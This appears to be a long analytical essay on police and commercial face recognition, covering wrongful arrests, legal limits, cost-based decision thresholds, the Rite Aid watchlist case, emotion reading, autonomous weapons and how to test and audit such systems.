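A list of errors also does not show whether police would have done better without the software. Witnesses picked innocent people from line-ups long before face recognition existed. If the software replaced even weaker leads, it could cause sixteen wrongful arrests and still reduce the total. If it mostly produced suspects in cases that police would otherwise have dropped, those arrests would add to the total. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar investigations with and without face recognition searches.

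### Crimes solved and suspects cleared

Police argue that the same searches identify real offenders, and there is no reason to doubt that many do. Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition* describes a murder case in which police suspected a man named Tolbert after a face recognition search. They obtained a warrant to search his home and found what they say was the murder weapon. Because they had not told the judge who issued the warrant about the face recognition, a trial judge excluded the evidence, and prosecutors appealed. If the police are right about the gun, the face recognition search identified the right man, but concealing it from the judge put the prosecution at risk.

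A search can also help an innocent suspect by pointing to somebody else. After Zibolski discovered the mistake in the Lipps case, Fargo police sent the actual surveillance footage to a state intelligence centre with trained staff, which returned other potential suspects. If detectives had done this at the start, Lipps might never have gone to jail.

Few figures exist for these benefits, and most measure something else. The Metropolitan Police's arrest figures come from live cameras, not from searches after a crime. British forces complained when a stricter threshold reduced the leads they got from the Police National Database, so they clearly find those searches useful. But a count of searches or leads does not show how many crimes police solved. To weigh the sixteen wrongful arrests against the benefits, we would need to know how many searches ended in a sound conviction and how many led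 police to drop an innocent suspect.

### New limits on arrests and line-ups

More than twenty American cities and other jurisdictions have banned police use of face recognition. Elsewhere, most of the pressure has come from lawsuits. A Louisiana sheriff's office paid $200,000 to Randal Quran Reid, a Georgia man who spent nearly a week in jail over a false match, as Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* reports.

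In 2024, after Woodruff's arrest, Detroit paid Robert Williams $300,000 and changed its rules as part of a settlement. Its police may no longer arrest someone on a face recognition result alone, or request a warrant based only on a result and a line-up derived from it.

Indiana's 2026 law forbids police from putting a suspect in a line-up unless they already have other evidence against that person. The law applies earlier than Detroit's rule, which is an advantage because witnesses' memories can change, and a witness who has picked a look-alike once may later remember his face as the culprit's. It also matches an American Psychological Association guideline, quoted by Argueta and colleagues, that police should have evidence against a person before a line-up.

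On the known facts, Indiana's rule would probably have prevented the line-ups that led to the arrests of Robert Williams, Woodruff and Dillon. It would not have helped Lipps or Choudhury, since no line-up appears in the accounts of their cases. Detroit's rule is broader because it also covers arrests based on a match alone. Neither rule, as described, requires officers to tell the judge about a poor probe image or an alibi.

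The Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet's model policy relies partly on test scores. It allows only algorithms that NIST has evaluated and requires a minimum accuracy, set by each department, for every demographic group. This should keep out poor software, but it can't stop an officer from treating a good program's result as proof. A model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) states that face recognition does not by itself establish probable cause.

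Osorio's case tested that principle in court. He says that Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, Kentucky, relied solely on face recognition to identify him as the man who had tried to cash a fraudulent cheque. *FEDERAL JUDGE RULES DETECTIVE CAN BE SUED FOR JAILING MAN*, in the newsletter Uniting Now (2026), reports that the search had returned two different men. The lawsuit does not explain why Kilmer chose Osorio. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank.

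On 6 November 2026, US District Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit. He held that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). He also refused, at this stage, to grant Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from lawsuits unless they violated clearly established law. The judge saw "good reason" to believe that Kilmer would not have got the warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

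Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the ruling does not establish what happened, because at this stage a judge asks only whether the plaintiff would have a case if his allegations were true. Other courts may disagree with the ruling, since a federal trial judge's decision does not bind them. The ruling concerns a match with no corroboration. In most of the known cases, police also had a witness who picked the software's candidate, and the ruling leaves open whether that counts as corroboration.

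## Why knowing who someone is does not settle how to treat them

Software that never confused two people would have prevented most of the known wrongful arrests. But police, shops and armies that used it would still have to decide what to do about the people it identified. The argument that accuracy cannot make this decision for them has four premises:

1. Face recognition supplies evidence about who a person is, and somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough to act on.
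2. How much is enough depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be, which is a question of values.
3. Even when a person's identity is certain, the case for stopping, excluding or attacking that person rests on a further claim, such as "he is a thief" or "she is a combatant".
4. Such claims depend on conduct, circumstances and disputed rules, which a face does not reveal.

If all four are true, even perfect identification does not settle how to treat someone.

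### How sure is sure enough

Let $p$ be the probability that the person in front of the camera is the one the police want. If they act, they risk harming the wrong person, at a cost of $C_{FP}$ (for "false positive"). If they do nothing, they risk letting the right person go, at a cost of $C_{FN}$ (for "false negative"). The expected cost of acting is $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$ and the expected cost of doing nothing is $p\,C_{FN}$. Acting is better when the first is smaller than the second, which is the case when

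$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits this rule to the computer scientist Charles Elkan. If a false positive is four times as costly as a false negative, for instance, one should act only when $p$ is above 80%, as *Classifier Calibration* (2021) works out. The next table applies the rule to four decisions, with invented costs:

| Decision | Cost of acting wrongly | Cost of wrongly doing nothing | Act if $p$ is above |
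|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock a phone | 99 (a stranger reads the owner's messages) | 1 (the owner types a passcode) | 99% |
| Stop a person wanted for shoplifting | 1 (an innocent person loses ten minutes) | 1 (a shoplifter walks on) | 50% |
| Stop a person wanted for a stabbing | 1 (an innocent person loses ten minutes) | 9 (an attacker walks on) | 10% |
| Arrest a person for shoplifting | 19 (an innocent person spends a night in a cell) | 1 (a shoplifter walks on) | 95% |

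The certainty required for an arrest depends only on how bad a wrongful arrest is relative to a missed shoplifter. Somebody who thinks it is 99 times as bad would require 99% certainty instead of 95%, and no experiment on faces could show which threshold is right. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we take that to mean that a wrongful arrest is ten times as bad as a missed shoplifter, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%, although he was writing about punishment, not arrest.

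In the earlier example of live cameras with an 18,000-face watchlist, about half the alerts were correct. Based on the figures in the table, such an alert is easily enough to justify stopping someone wanted for a stabbing, borderline for stopping a shoplifter, and far from enough for an arrest.

The rule can also be written with the likelihood ratio (LR) of a similarity score:

$$\text{LR} > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FN}} \times \frac{P(\text{different})}{P(\text{same})}$$

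Everything in the formula is a matter of fact except the ratio of harms, which is a value judgment about how much worse it is to act against the wrong person than to miss the right one. If the odds that a passer-by is on the list are 1 to 5,000, stopping a suspected shoplifter requires a likelihood ratio above 5,000, and arresting one requires a ratio above 95,000.

The rule has several limits. *To do or not to do* (2021) points out that it needs calibrated probabilities, not scores that only rank cases, so a police force cannot apply it directly to similarity scores. The harm from missing someone also differs from one wanted person to the next, so a live system with one threshold for its whole watchlist treats a missed murderer and a missed shoplifter as equally bad. The rule also adds up harms as if they all fell on one person, when a false alert harms an innocent passer-by and a missed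 offender harms the public. British police chiefs made a judgment of this kind when they raised the threshold for the Police National Database and then lowered it again to get more leads.

Perfect software would remove the value judgment from the question of identity. The probability $p$ would always be 0 or 1, and the rule would give the same answer whatever the costs. So the first two premises matter only as long as the software makes mistakes, at least if $p$ is the probability that two pictures show one person. But an officer who arrests somebody needs to know whether that person committed the crime. If a wrong identification gives no grounds for an arrest, then

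$$P(\text{guilty}) = P(\text{same person}) \times P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{same person})$$

Face recognition helps only with the first factor. In Angela Lipps's case, the first factor may have been 1 while the second was close to 0. The harm each of the two mistakes would do then matters again, because the evidence of guilt is still uncertain.

### Who should make the value judgment

Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about whether scientists can leave such judgments to other people. They call the chance of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk". Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong the evidence has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We need to be more certain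 that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. The evidence might be good enough for a vet who wants to vaccinate a pet monkey but not for a doctor who wants to vaccinate a child. If the laboratory declares the batch safe or unsafe, it will serve one of them badly. It should state the probability that the batch is free of live virus and let each of them decide.

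Jeffrey's argument fits face recognition well. A developer does not know whether a customer will use the software to unlock phones or to arrest people, so no default threshold can suit everyone. If developers supplied calibrated likelihood ratios, the people who know what the result is for could weigh the harm of a false match against the harm of a missed one.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who announces that the probability is 95% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 95%, which could also be a mistake. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he conceded that his view had great and possibly fatal difficulties. One is that it requires a satisfactory theory of how evidence gives a hypothesis its probability.

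In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) raised a more practical objection to Jeffrey, that scientists make risky choices long before they have a probability to report. Her main example is a study of female rats given dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists examined the same microscope slides of the rats' livers three times. Among the 50 rats on the middle dose, they counted 20 with tumours in 1978, 27 in 1980 and 9 in 1990. For the last count, seven experts settled their disagreements over difficult slides by majority vote.

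A pathologist who counts every borderline slide as healthy makes dioxin look safer and puts public health at risk, while one who counts them all as tumours may burden industry with needless regulation. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would help, but this was only partly possible here because the higher doses visibly damaged the liver. Douglas thinks values should affect only how much evidence a scientist demands, given the consequences of being wrong, and not what the scientist sees on a slide.

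Testers of face recognition make similar choices when they decide whether to leave out twins, how to count pictures the software cannot process, and whether to call an alert "true" if officers have only compared the two images. These choices affect the error rates that a police force receives, and the force cannot reweigh those rates unless the tester publishes the details. Jeffrey's division of labour is still good advice for setting the final threshold, but it only moves the value judgment from the developer to the police.

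### Questions that a face cannot answer

The Federation of American Scientists notes that there is an objectively correct answer to whether two photographs show the same person. That answer can usually be checked against fingerprints, DNA or documents, but there is no comparable way to check whether a person is "suspicious".

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) explain the difference with the social science concept of a construct. This is something people want to measure but cannot observe directly, such as social status, a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of committing another crime. Researchers have to infer it from something they can observe, and construct validity is how well the result measures what they meant to measure.

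American courts use a program called COMPAS to score defendants from one to ten for the risk of reoffending. Its developers defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years. This definition counts an innocent person arrested by mistake as a reoffender and misses a burglar whom police never catch. COMPAS could therefore predict arrests perfectly and still be a poor measure of crime. Comparing it with other programs may not reveal the problem, because those that also rely on arrests will tend to give similar scores.

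Some constructs are also contested, meaning that people disagree about how to define them. Jacobs and Wallach give fairness as an example, and "suspicious" is at least as contested. Two officers may disagree about whether a man walking up and down outside a bank is suspicious even if they agree on everything he has done. Better measurement cannot resolve this, because they disagree about what counts as suspicious.

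"Dangerous" is easier to test because it involves a prediction that may come true. But if the police detain everyone a program labels dangerous, they won't find out how many of those people would have hurt someone. Somebody also has to decide how likely and how serious the harm must be before a person counts as dangerous.

Knowing who someone is comes closest to settling how to treat them when somebody has already made that decision. An officer who knows that someone is the person named in a valid arrest warrant knows nearly everything the law requires for an arrest. Finding a missing child is similar, and the Federation of American Scientists says that police in New Delhi used face recognition to identify almost 3,000 missing children. In these cases, a judge or a parent decided what should happen before the camera recorded anyone. The result is only as good as that earlier decision, so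 a correct alert from an out-of-date watchlist may not justify a stop.

### Rite Aid's "persons of interest"

In December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, filed a complaint alleging that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had secretly used face recognition to keep "persons of interest" out of its stores. According to the FTC's summary, the system ran in hundreds of stores from at least 2012 until 2020, and a proposed settlement would ban the chain from using the technology for security for five years. VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years* quotes a statement in which Rite Aid described the system as a pilot in "a limited number of stores" that had ended more than three years earlier.

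Much of the complaint is about bad matches. One database entry produced over 900 alerts in five days, in more than 130 stores across the country. The system matched a Black woman to a picture that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair", and they called the police before they noticed the mistake. Employees also stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. Perfect software would have prevented all of these errors, so they are a good reason to improve it.

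More accurate face recognition would not have corrected the chain's watchlist, which contained at least tens of thousands of people. The chain added people it believed had committed or attempted a crime in a store, and people named in police notices. The complaint alleges that it trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible" and generally kept the pictures indefinitely. The complaint mentions no hearing or appeal. The label "person of interest" therefore often meant only that an employee had suspected somebody, perhaps years before.

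For most people on the list, the system's instructions were to approach them, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused. For others, the instructions were to observe them and "provide customer service", but employees recorded asking these people to leave more often than observing them. Most entries did not include a name. Staff usually could not see the score behind an alert, so they could not require a stronger match for calling the police than for observing someone.

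Rite Aid also chose which stores would use face recognition. About 80% of all its stores were in areas where White people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with face recognition were in areas where another group was larger. Even a perfectly accurate system in the same stores would have scanned Black, Asian and Latino customers more than others.

Better software would have made things worse for somebody whom an employee had wrongly accused of theft. A perfect system would recognise her in every store for as long as her picture stayed on the watchlist, including stores where a poor system might miss her.

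### Reading anger and intent

Instead of using a watchlist, some programs try to judge from people's faces what they feel or intend. This approach predates the software. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reports that the FBI and the US airport security agency trained agents to find terrorists by looking for emotions and intentions in faces.

Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence on facial expressions of anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But people express the same emotion in different ways, and the same expression can accompany different emotions or none. For example, a person may scowl because he is concentrating. Researchers have also not studied the effects of culture and context enough.

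Barrett told The Times in *Scientists frown at technology’s ability to read facial expressions* (2019) that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry. Suppose that 100 of the 2,000 people in an airport queue are angry, and that the other 1,900 scowl 5% of the time. A camera that detects scowls perfectly will then pick out 25 angry people, most of whom are probably angry about the queue, and 95 people who are not angry. Only about one in five of the people it picks out is angry.

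Later studies have had mixed results. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, researchers analysed photographs of actors posing in response to detailed scenarios. Fear, happiness and surprise were the only emotions the actors portrayed with moderate reliability, and people judged the same face differently when they knew the scenario.

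*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* gives more support to the idea that faces reveal feelings. It covers thousands of reactions to 2,185 videos in North America, Europe and Japan. The average facial response to a video predicted the average feelings it produced "with remarkable accuracy", but individuals varied a great deal. Such averages may be good enough for a film studio testing whether a comedy is funny, but a border officer has to judge one traveller.

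Programs are now as good as experts at some versions of judging emotions from faces. Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, tested eleven models that can answer questions about images. They used 2,500 portraits that four psychology experts had rated for 40 emotions on a scale from 0 to 7. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

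| Who agrees with an individual expert | Weighted kappa, five clearest emotions |
|---|---|
| The models, from their written ratings | 0.425 |
| Another expert | 0.468 |
| The models, from the probability they give to "yes" | 0.553 |
| The average of three other experts | 0.563 |

When Hallmen and colleagues used the probabilities, all eleven models agreed with an expert better than a second expert did, which one could call superhuman. However, the ratings record only what the experts thought they saw, because image generators had made the portraits and nobody in them felt anything. For one face, the four experts rated relief at 7, 3, 0 and 0. Over all 40 emotions, the kappa between two experts was only 0.202.

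Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, warn against confusing how people respond to an expression with how accurately they can tell what the other person feels. Most research uses posed faces, which cannot be used to measure that accuracy. Even perfect agreement between a program and the experts would not show that the program can tell what someone feels.

Video is harder for the models. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) finds that they mistake rare emotions for common ones and make little use of the order of the frames. In *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025), models rated how positive or negative recorded parliamentary speeches were. Their ratings matched human ratings less well when they used the video than when they used only the transcript. Newer models may well overcome these weaknesses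 and recognise expressions better, but they would still have to infer a feeling from an expression, and then predict from that feeling what the person is about to do.

### Combatants, civilians and people who surrender

In war, a mistake about how to treat someone can be fatal, and knowing who they are does not settle whether soldiers may attack them. The law of war allows soldiers to attack enemy combatants but not civilians. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, civilians lose their protection if they take a direct part in the fighting, but only for as long as they do so. Combatants gain protection when they surrender or when wounds leave them unable to fight. A person can therefore go from being a lawful target to being protected within minutes, while their face and identity stay the same.

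Identity sometimes matters. If an army recognises an enemy general, it knows that he belongs to the enemy's armed forces, so it may usually attack him, even while he is asleep. It still has to check that he is not surrendering and that the attack would not kill too many civilians in proportion to the military advantage, and there is no agreed number for how many is too many.

The law is harder to apply to fighters without uniforms. In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross published guidance on what counts as taking a direct part in hostilities. It includes driving ammunition to the front line, but not driving it from the factory to a port. A camera could identify the driver, the lorry and the ammunition in both cases, but to tell them apart an army has to know where the lorry is going and why. Military lawyers have also disputed parts of the guidance, so two armies with the same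 information could reach different conclusions.

If there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, the protocol requires armies to treat that person as one, but it does not specify how much doubt is enough.

### The case for leaving more to machines

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has made the best-known case that machines could treat people in war better than soldiers do. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he claims only that robots could break the laws of war less often than humans, not that they would be perfect. Soldiers' conduct sets a low standard for this comparison. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, about one in ten soldiers and marines said they had mistreated civilians or damaged their property unnecessarily, and fewer than half agreed that they should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect.

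Arkin argues that robots would not act out of fear, anger or revenge. They could combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. They would also be less likely to interpret what they see to fit what they expect, which people tend to do under stress. Better perception would have saved the 290 people killed in 1988 when the crew of an American warship, the USS Vincennes, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down.

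People are bad at comparing strangers' faces, and a police officer who stops someone on a hunch also applies a threshold. His is unstated and may change with his mood, whereas a program's is a number that others can read, test and change. Anyone who objects to the value judgment in the software should therefore also object to the officer's.

These are good arguments, and they show that it would be a mistake to oppose accurate software because it is "only" accurate. Part of Arkin's argument doesn't depend on perception. If a robot hesitates, the army may lose a machine rather than a soldier's life. Wrongly holding fire therefore does less harm when a robot does it, so the robot should have to be surer than a soldier before it shoots. But the army decides whether to program it that way, and a commander who values speed could set a much lower threshold.

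Better perception is necessary but not sufficient for treating people correctly. It would have helped the crew of the Vincennes because their mistake was about a fact they could have checked. It would help much less with a man who carries a rifle near a village. He might be a fighter, a policeman or a farmer guarding his goats, and a sharper picture of the rifle would not show which he is. Arkin proposes software that would block any attack that breaks the laws of war. This could work well for clear rules, such as a ban on firing at a marked hospital, but where lawyers disagree about the law, a programmer has to choose one interpretation.

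Improving one step can also lead people to rely more on the next. Suppose a chain of shops has a list of 1,000 alleged thieves, 100 of whom are innocent, and that all of them visit. Its old software recognises half the people on the list and mistakes 60 other customers for them. The chain turns away 50 innocent people who are on the list and 60 who are not, or 110 in all. New software that makes no mistakes recognises everyone on the list, so the chain turns away 100 innocent people, only 9% fewer than before.

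If the chain likes the new software so much that it doubles the list, and the same share of the accusations are false, it will turn away 200 innocent people. There is only indirect evidence that organisations behave this way. Volunteers needed less resemblance to judge that two faces belonged to the same person when they believed a computer had labelled them that way, and detectives have treated matches as proof although, under their own policies, matches were only leads. The chain could avoid the problem by putting some of its effort into checking the accusations. If it removed 90 of the 100 innocent people from the original list, even the old software would wrong only 65 people, fewer than the perfect software would with the original list left unchanged.

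## What tests would justify relying on the software

A police force that wants to act on face recognition results needs evidence about its own cameras, database, threshold and reviewers, and about the arrests that follow. Most published tests cover only the algorithm. The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), describes three kinds of test, none of which can supply all of this evidence alone.

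### Technology, scenario and operational tests

In a technology test, testers run algorithms on a stored collection of images that the developers have never seen. The collection stays the same, so testers can repeat the test exactly and compare next year's version of an algorithm with this year's. NIST's evaluations are technology tests. The National Physical Laboratory's test of Corsight's software is also one, because although the video came from real police deployments, the laboratory ran the software on the recordings afterwards.

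A scenario test covers a complete system, including the camera, in a place that resembles the intended one. The testers recruit the people who walk past the camera, and they know who each person is. An operational test observes the system in real use, where the testers control very little and often cannot establish who somebody was. ISO/IEC describes the results of operational tests as not repeatable.

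| Test | A claim it can support | A claim it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Version 6 makes fewer errors than version 5 on these photographs | Our cameras will find nine wanted people in ten |
| Scenario | This camera finds nine volunteers in ten at an entrance like ours | Our officers respond properly to alerts |
| Operational | Officers confirmed 95 of last year's 100 alerts | Few wanted people walked past unnoticed |

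Most biometric tests are technology or scenario tests, according to ISO/IEC (2007), an older part of the same standard.

Police trials show how much the choice of test matters. Yeung and Li's *From ‘wild west’ to ‘responsible’ AI testing ‘in-the-wild’* (2025) compares live trials in London, South Wales, Berlin and Nice between 2016 and 2020. The London and Welsh police looked for people who were actually wanted, so they could see whether alerts led to arrests, but not how many wanted people the cameras missed. Officers could not stop everyone the system flagged in the crowds, so even the count of false alerts was incomplete. They also had to guess the ethnicity of the people flagged.

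For the first phase of the Berlin trial, the organisers recruited 312 volunteers at Südkreuz railway station, put their photographs on the watchlist and gave each of them a transmitter. The transmitters recorded when a volunteer was near a camera, so the organisers could count misses as well as correct alerts for three suppliers' products. But nobody in the trial was wanted, so it could not show whether the technology helps police catch anyone.

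Yeung and Li distinguish functional performance, which the Berlin test measured, from operational effectiveness, which the London and South Wales tests sought to measure. A police force needs evidence of both. Yeung and Li also want testers to write down a test's purpose and criteria for success before it starts. The South Wales police's stated aim was to "test overall utility", which almost any result could satisfy.

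### What a test without errors proves

The trial in Nice lasted three days, and its official report called it a success. The test of one-to-one matching had eight volunteers, including one in disguise and one whose photograph was 40 years old. Even recognising all eight, though impressive, would have provided little information about the software's error rate.

If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of getting through $n$ independent trials without an error is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result one time in twenty satisfies

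$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 300 independent trials produce no errors, one can be 95% confident that the error rate is 1% or less. The approximation is poor for very small tests, but the exact formula gives 31% for eight volunteers. Even a perfect result in Nice would have been compatible with software that fails on almost a third of people.

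The next table applies $3/n$ to the National Physical Laboratory's volunteers. At strict enough thresholds, neither Corsight's nor Cognitec's software falsely matched any of them.

| People with no false match | Number | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|
| All volunteers | 401 | 0.75% (1 in 134) |
| Black women | 60 | 5% (1 in 20) |
| Asian men | 45 | 6.7% (1 in 15) |
| Needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.1% |

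These limits apply to a gallery of about 180,000 faces. If false matches fall in proportion to the size of the gallery, as the laboratory assumes for Corsight's software, the limit for Black women falls to 0.5% with a watchlist of 18,000 and to 0.05% with one of 1,800. The clean result therefore supports a promise of fewer than one false alert per 1,000 Black women with the watchlist of 1,800, but not with the one of 18,000. To support that promise for any one group without assuming proportionality, the police would need to test about 3,000 people from that group against a watchlist of the size they use.

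The laboratory's 3,914 non-mated searches on Cognitec's software don't support a figure of $3/3{,}914$, or about one in 1,300, because they came from the same 401 people, and someone who resembles a face in the gallery is likely to match it repeatedly. In the Corsight test, one volunteer seems to have caused five of the seven false alerts at the threshold Essex Police use. The published standard error of the false alert rate, 0.13 percentage points, is about twice what 3,988 independent walks would give, so by that measure the walks were worth only about 1,000 walks by different people. Repeated walks do add information, as ISO/IEC also points out, but much less than the same number of walks by different people would.

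A test that allows no errors can also reject good software. Software with a true error rate of one in 10,000, ten times better than required, has a 26% chance of making at least one error among 3,000 people and failing. A test of 6,300 people that allows up to two errors gives the same protection against bad software, and software with the one-in-10,000 rate would pass it 97% of the time.

Records from real use can cover far more faces than volunteer tests. Essex Police scanned 353,000 faces between April and July 2026 and recorded no false alerts, which puts the highest plausible false alert rate at about one in 118,000. Many of these people probably walked past more than once, but even if each did so ten times, the limit would be about one in 12,000. This is much better evidence of a low overall rate than any volunteer test has produced. It cannot show that the rate is low for Black women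 or teenagers, because nobody knows how many of the faces were theirs.

The laboratory's criterion for fairness accepts differences between groups that could be due to chance. This makes a smaller test easier to pass, because with few volunteers even a large difference could be due to chance. The laboratory acknowledges that fewer than 401 volunteers would have made differences harder to detect. It would be safer to require the police to show that the highest plausible error rate in every group is below an agreed limit. The software would then be less likely to pass a small test, and somebody would have to run a larger one.

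### The police's own pictures and database

A test for a particular police force should use pictures from the cameras that supply its searches. Volunteers in hoods and hats can walk through a shop or along a street at night, and the testers can take stills from the recordings as a detective would. The stored photographs should be as old as those in the real database. The ISO/IEC standard requires the time between the two pictures to suit the intended use, because faces change. The National Physical Laboratory describes its Corsight test as conforming to the standard, but it took the watchlist photographs on the same day as the video.

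Accuracy depends heavily on the pictures, even when they are fairly good. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the program that did best on mugshots in NIST's testing missed about one match in 500 with them, but about one in 30 when it compared pictures from a kiosk with visa photographs. Stills from security cameras are usually worse than mugshots or kiosk pictures.

Police also alter pictures before a search. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* mentions an officer who copied facial features from sharp photographs and pasted them onto a poor picture of a suspect. Another detective got no result from a surveillance still, thought the man looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, and searched with a photograph of Harrelson instead. No test of ordinary photographs covers such methods, so a force has to test them separately or forbid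 them. (It should forbid the second one.)

If the software misses most of the volunteers in pictures from a certain kind of camera, or names a wrong person about as often as the right one, the police force should stop searching with those pictures.

The test should also use the real database, because Britain's Police National Database is roughly a hundred times as large as the laboratory's gallery. Testers could submit pictures of volunteers whom the police have never photographed, so that any match would be false. If a volunteer is in the database, testers could hide that person's stored pictures during the search. Three thousand such searches would equal less than four days of the system's normal traffic.

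The testers have to report the results for each group at the threshold the police actually use. ISO/IEC requires testers to report the threshold used in the test and any different threshold recommended for real use. It also advises against summarizing a system with a single number such as the area under the curve. When the police keep their threshold secret, outsiders cannot tell which of the published error rates applies.

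Tests on good portraits do not show how much error rates will differ between groups in practice. When Cuellar and colleagues experimented with artificial faces, they found that as pictures got worse, differences in false positives shrank while differences in misses grew. Estimates also vary widely. Among the ten leading programs in NIST's one-to-one test, the average false match rate for West Africans was about 23 times that for Eastern Europeans. Brendan Klare, the chief scientist of a leading face recognition company, told the Federation of American Scientists that the difference between racial groups in practice is a factor of about 1.5. Both figures may be right, since the people, pictures and thresholds may differ, but a police force shouldn't choose the one it prefers. If the upper limit on any group's false match rate exceeds the rate the force has promised, the force should raise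 the threshold or replace the software.

### Testing again after every change

A new software version or threshold makes the old results unreliable. With Corsight's software, raising the threshold by 3.5 points roughly halves the false alert rate, and lowering it by the same amount doubles it. A supplier's update may also change the scale of the scores, so that a threshold of 55 is stricter or looser than before.

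Technology tests are the best way to check an update, because the same pictures go through both versions and nothing else changes. The pictures must stay secret, as NIST's do. The standard also excludes anyone whose images a developer has used to build or adjust the system. The National Physical Laboratory has used its 401 volunteers to test software from several companies, which saves money but makes secrecy more important. If the new version does worse for any group, the force should keep the old one until it knows why.

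### Planting cases with known answers

The laboratory tested Cognitec's and Corsight's software without human reviewers. Edakoth and colleagues point out that the ISO/IEC standards concentrate on algorithms, while the professional guidelines for facial reviewers treat the review as a separate task and deal mainly with procedure. Neither shows how often the software and a reviewer together name an innocent person. Testing the software and the reviewer separately can't establish this either, because the faces that fool the software are also unusually likely to fool the reviewer.

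The police could measure how reliable these judgments are by planting test cases among the real ones. Testers would photograph volunteers with ordinary cameras and submit the pictures as routine requests. Only some of the volunteers would be in the database. Reviewers would know that the force plants cases, but not which ones. Each case would go through all the usual steps, including the investigator's check of the match. A supervisor would stop the case before anybody contacted the person named or put the name in a file, since that person is real and knows nothing about the test.

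The most important result is

$$\text{false lead rate} = \frac{\text{planted searches for absent people that end with a name}}{\text{all planted searches for absent people}}$$

Such a test can be fairly small because people make mistakes often. Under the ISO/IEC "rule of 30", a test that records at least 30 errors gives 90% confidence that the true error rate is within 30% of the measured one. If the process identifies an innocent person in a fifth of the planted searches for absent people, 150 such searches will produce about 30 errors and put the true rate between 14% and 26%. If it identifies nobody in 150 searches, the rate is probably below 2%.

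The planted cases should include convincing look-alikes. Testers could find these among the software's highest-scoring false matches, as Edakoth and colleagues did. A force that wants to know its usual error rate needs ordinary cases as well.

The test also needs a realistic share of searches for people who are not in the database, because that share can affect how reviewers answer. Police forces don't know the true share in their own searches, but they could vary it among the planted cases to see how much the results change.

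The acceptable false lead rate depends on what the police do with the names. But if the reviewers remove hardly any of the software's false matches, the force cannot cite human review as a safeguard. The force should also check how many correct matches the reviewers discard, because reviewers who rejected every match would have a false lead rate of zero.

### Following every search to its outcome

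Tests with planted cases end before any officer contacts a suspect. To find out what happens next, the police have to follow real searches, including the unsuccessful ones. The Federation of American Scientists suggests keeping audit trails of all searches and their outcomes, and publishing the total numbers of searches, arrests and wrong identifications.

Suppose a force audits 1,000 searches (the numbers are invented):

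| Outcome | Searches |
|---|---|
| The reviewer passed on no name | 600 |
| Investigators dropped the name without contacting the person | 200 |
| Police questioned the person but made no arrest | 100 |
| Arrest and conviction | 60 |
| Arrest, and later proof that it was the wrong person | 4 |
| Arrest, but the case ended without settling who did it | 36 |

The force could truthfully announce 60 convictions and four mistakes, but nobody knows how many of the 36 people in the last row were innocent. Even if all the convictions are sound, anywhere between 4% and 40% of the arrests were wrongful. An independent team could narrow this range by reinvestigating a random sample of those 36 cases. The table also includes 300 people whose names the search gave to investigators but whom the police never arrested. Some were surely the right people, but the search misidentified the others, and they would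 not appear in any list of wrongful arrests.

Searches that produced no name are useful too. If most of them come from one type of camera, its pictures may be too poor to search with. If planted searches with similar pictures usually find people who are in the database, many of the real failures are probably searches for people who are not in it.

An audit has to run long enough for mistaken arrests to come to light. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after police ran a face recognition search on a grainy picture of a man whose face was partly covered. It took two years to clear his name, so a police force that ended its audit after one year would not have counted his arrest as a mistake.

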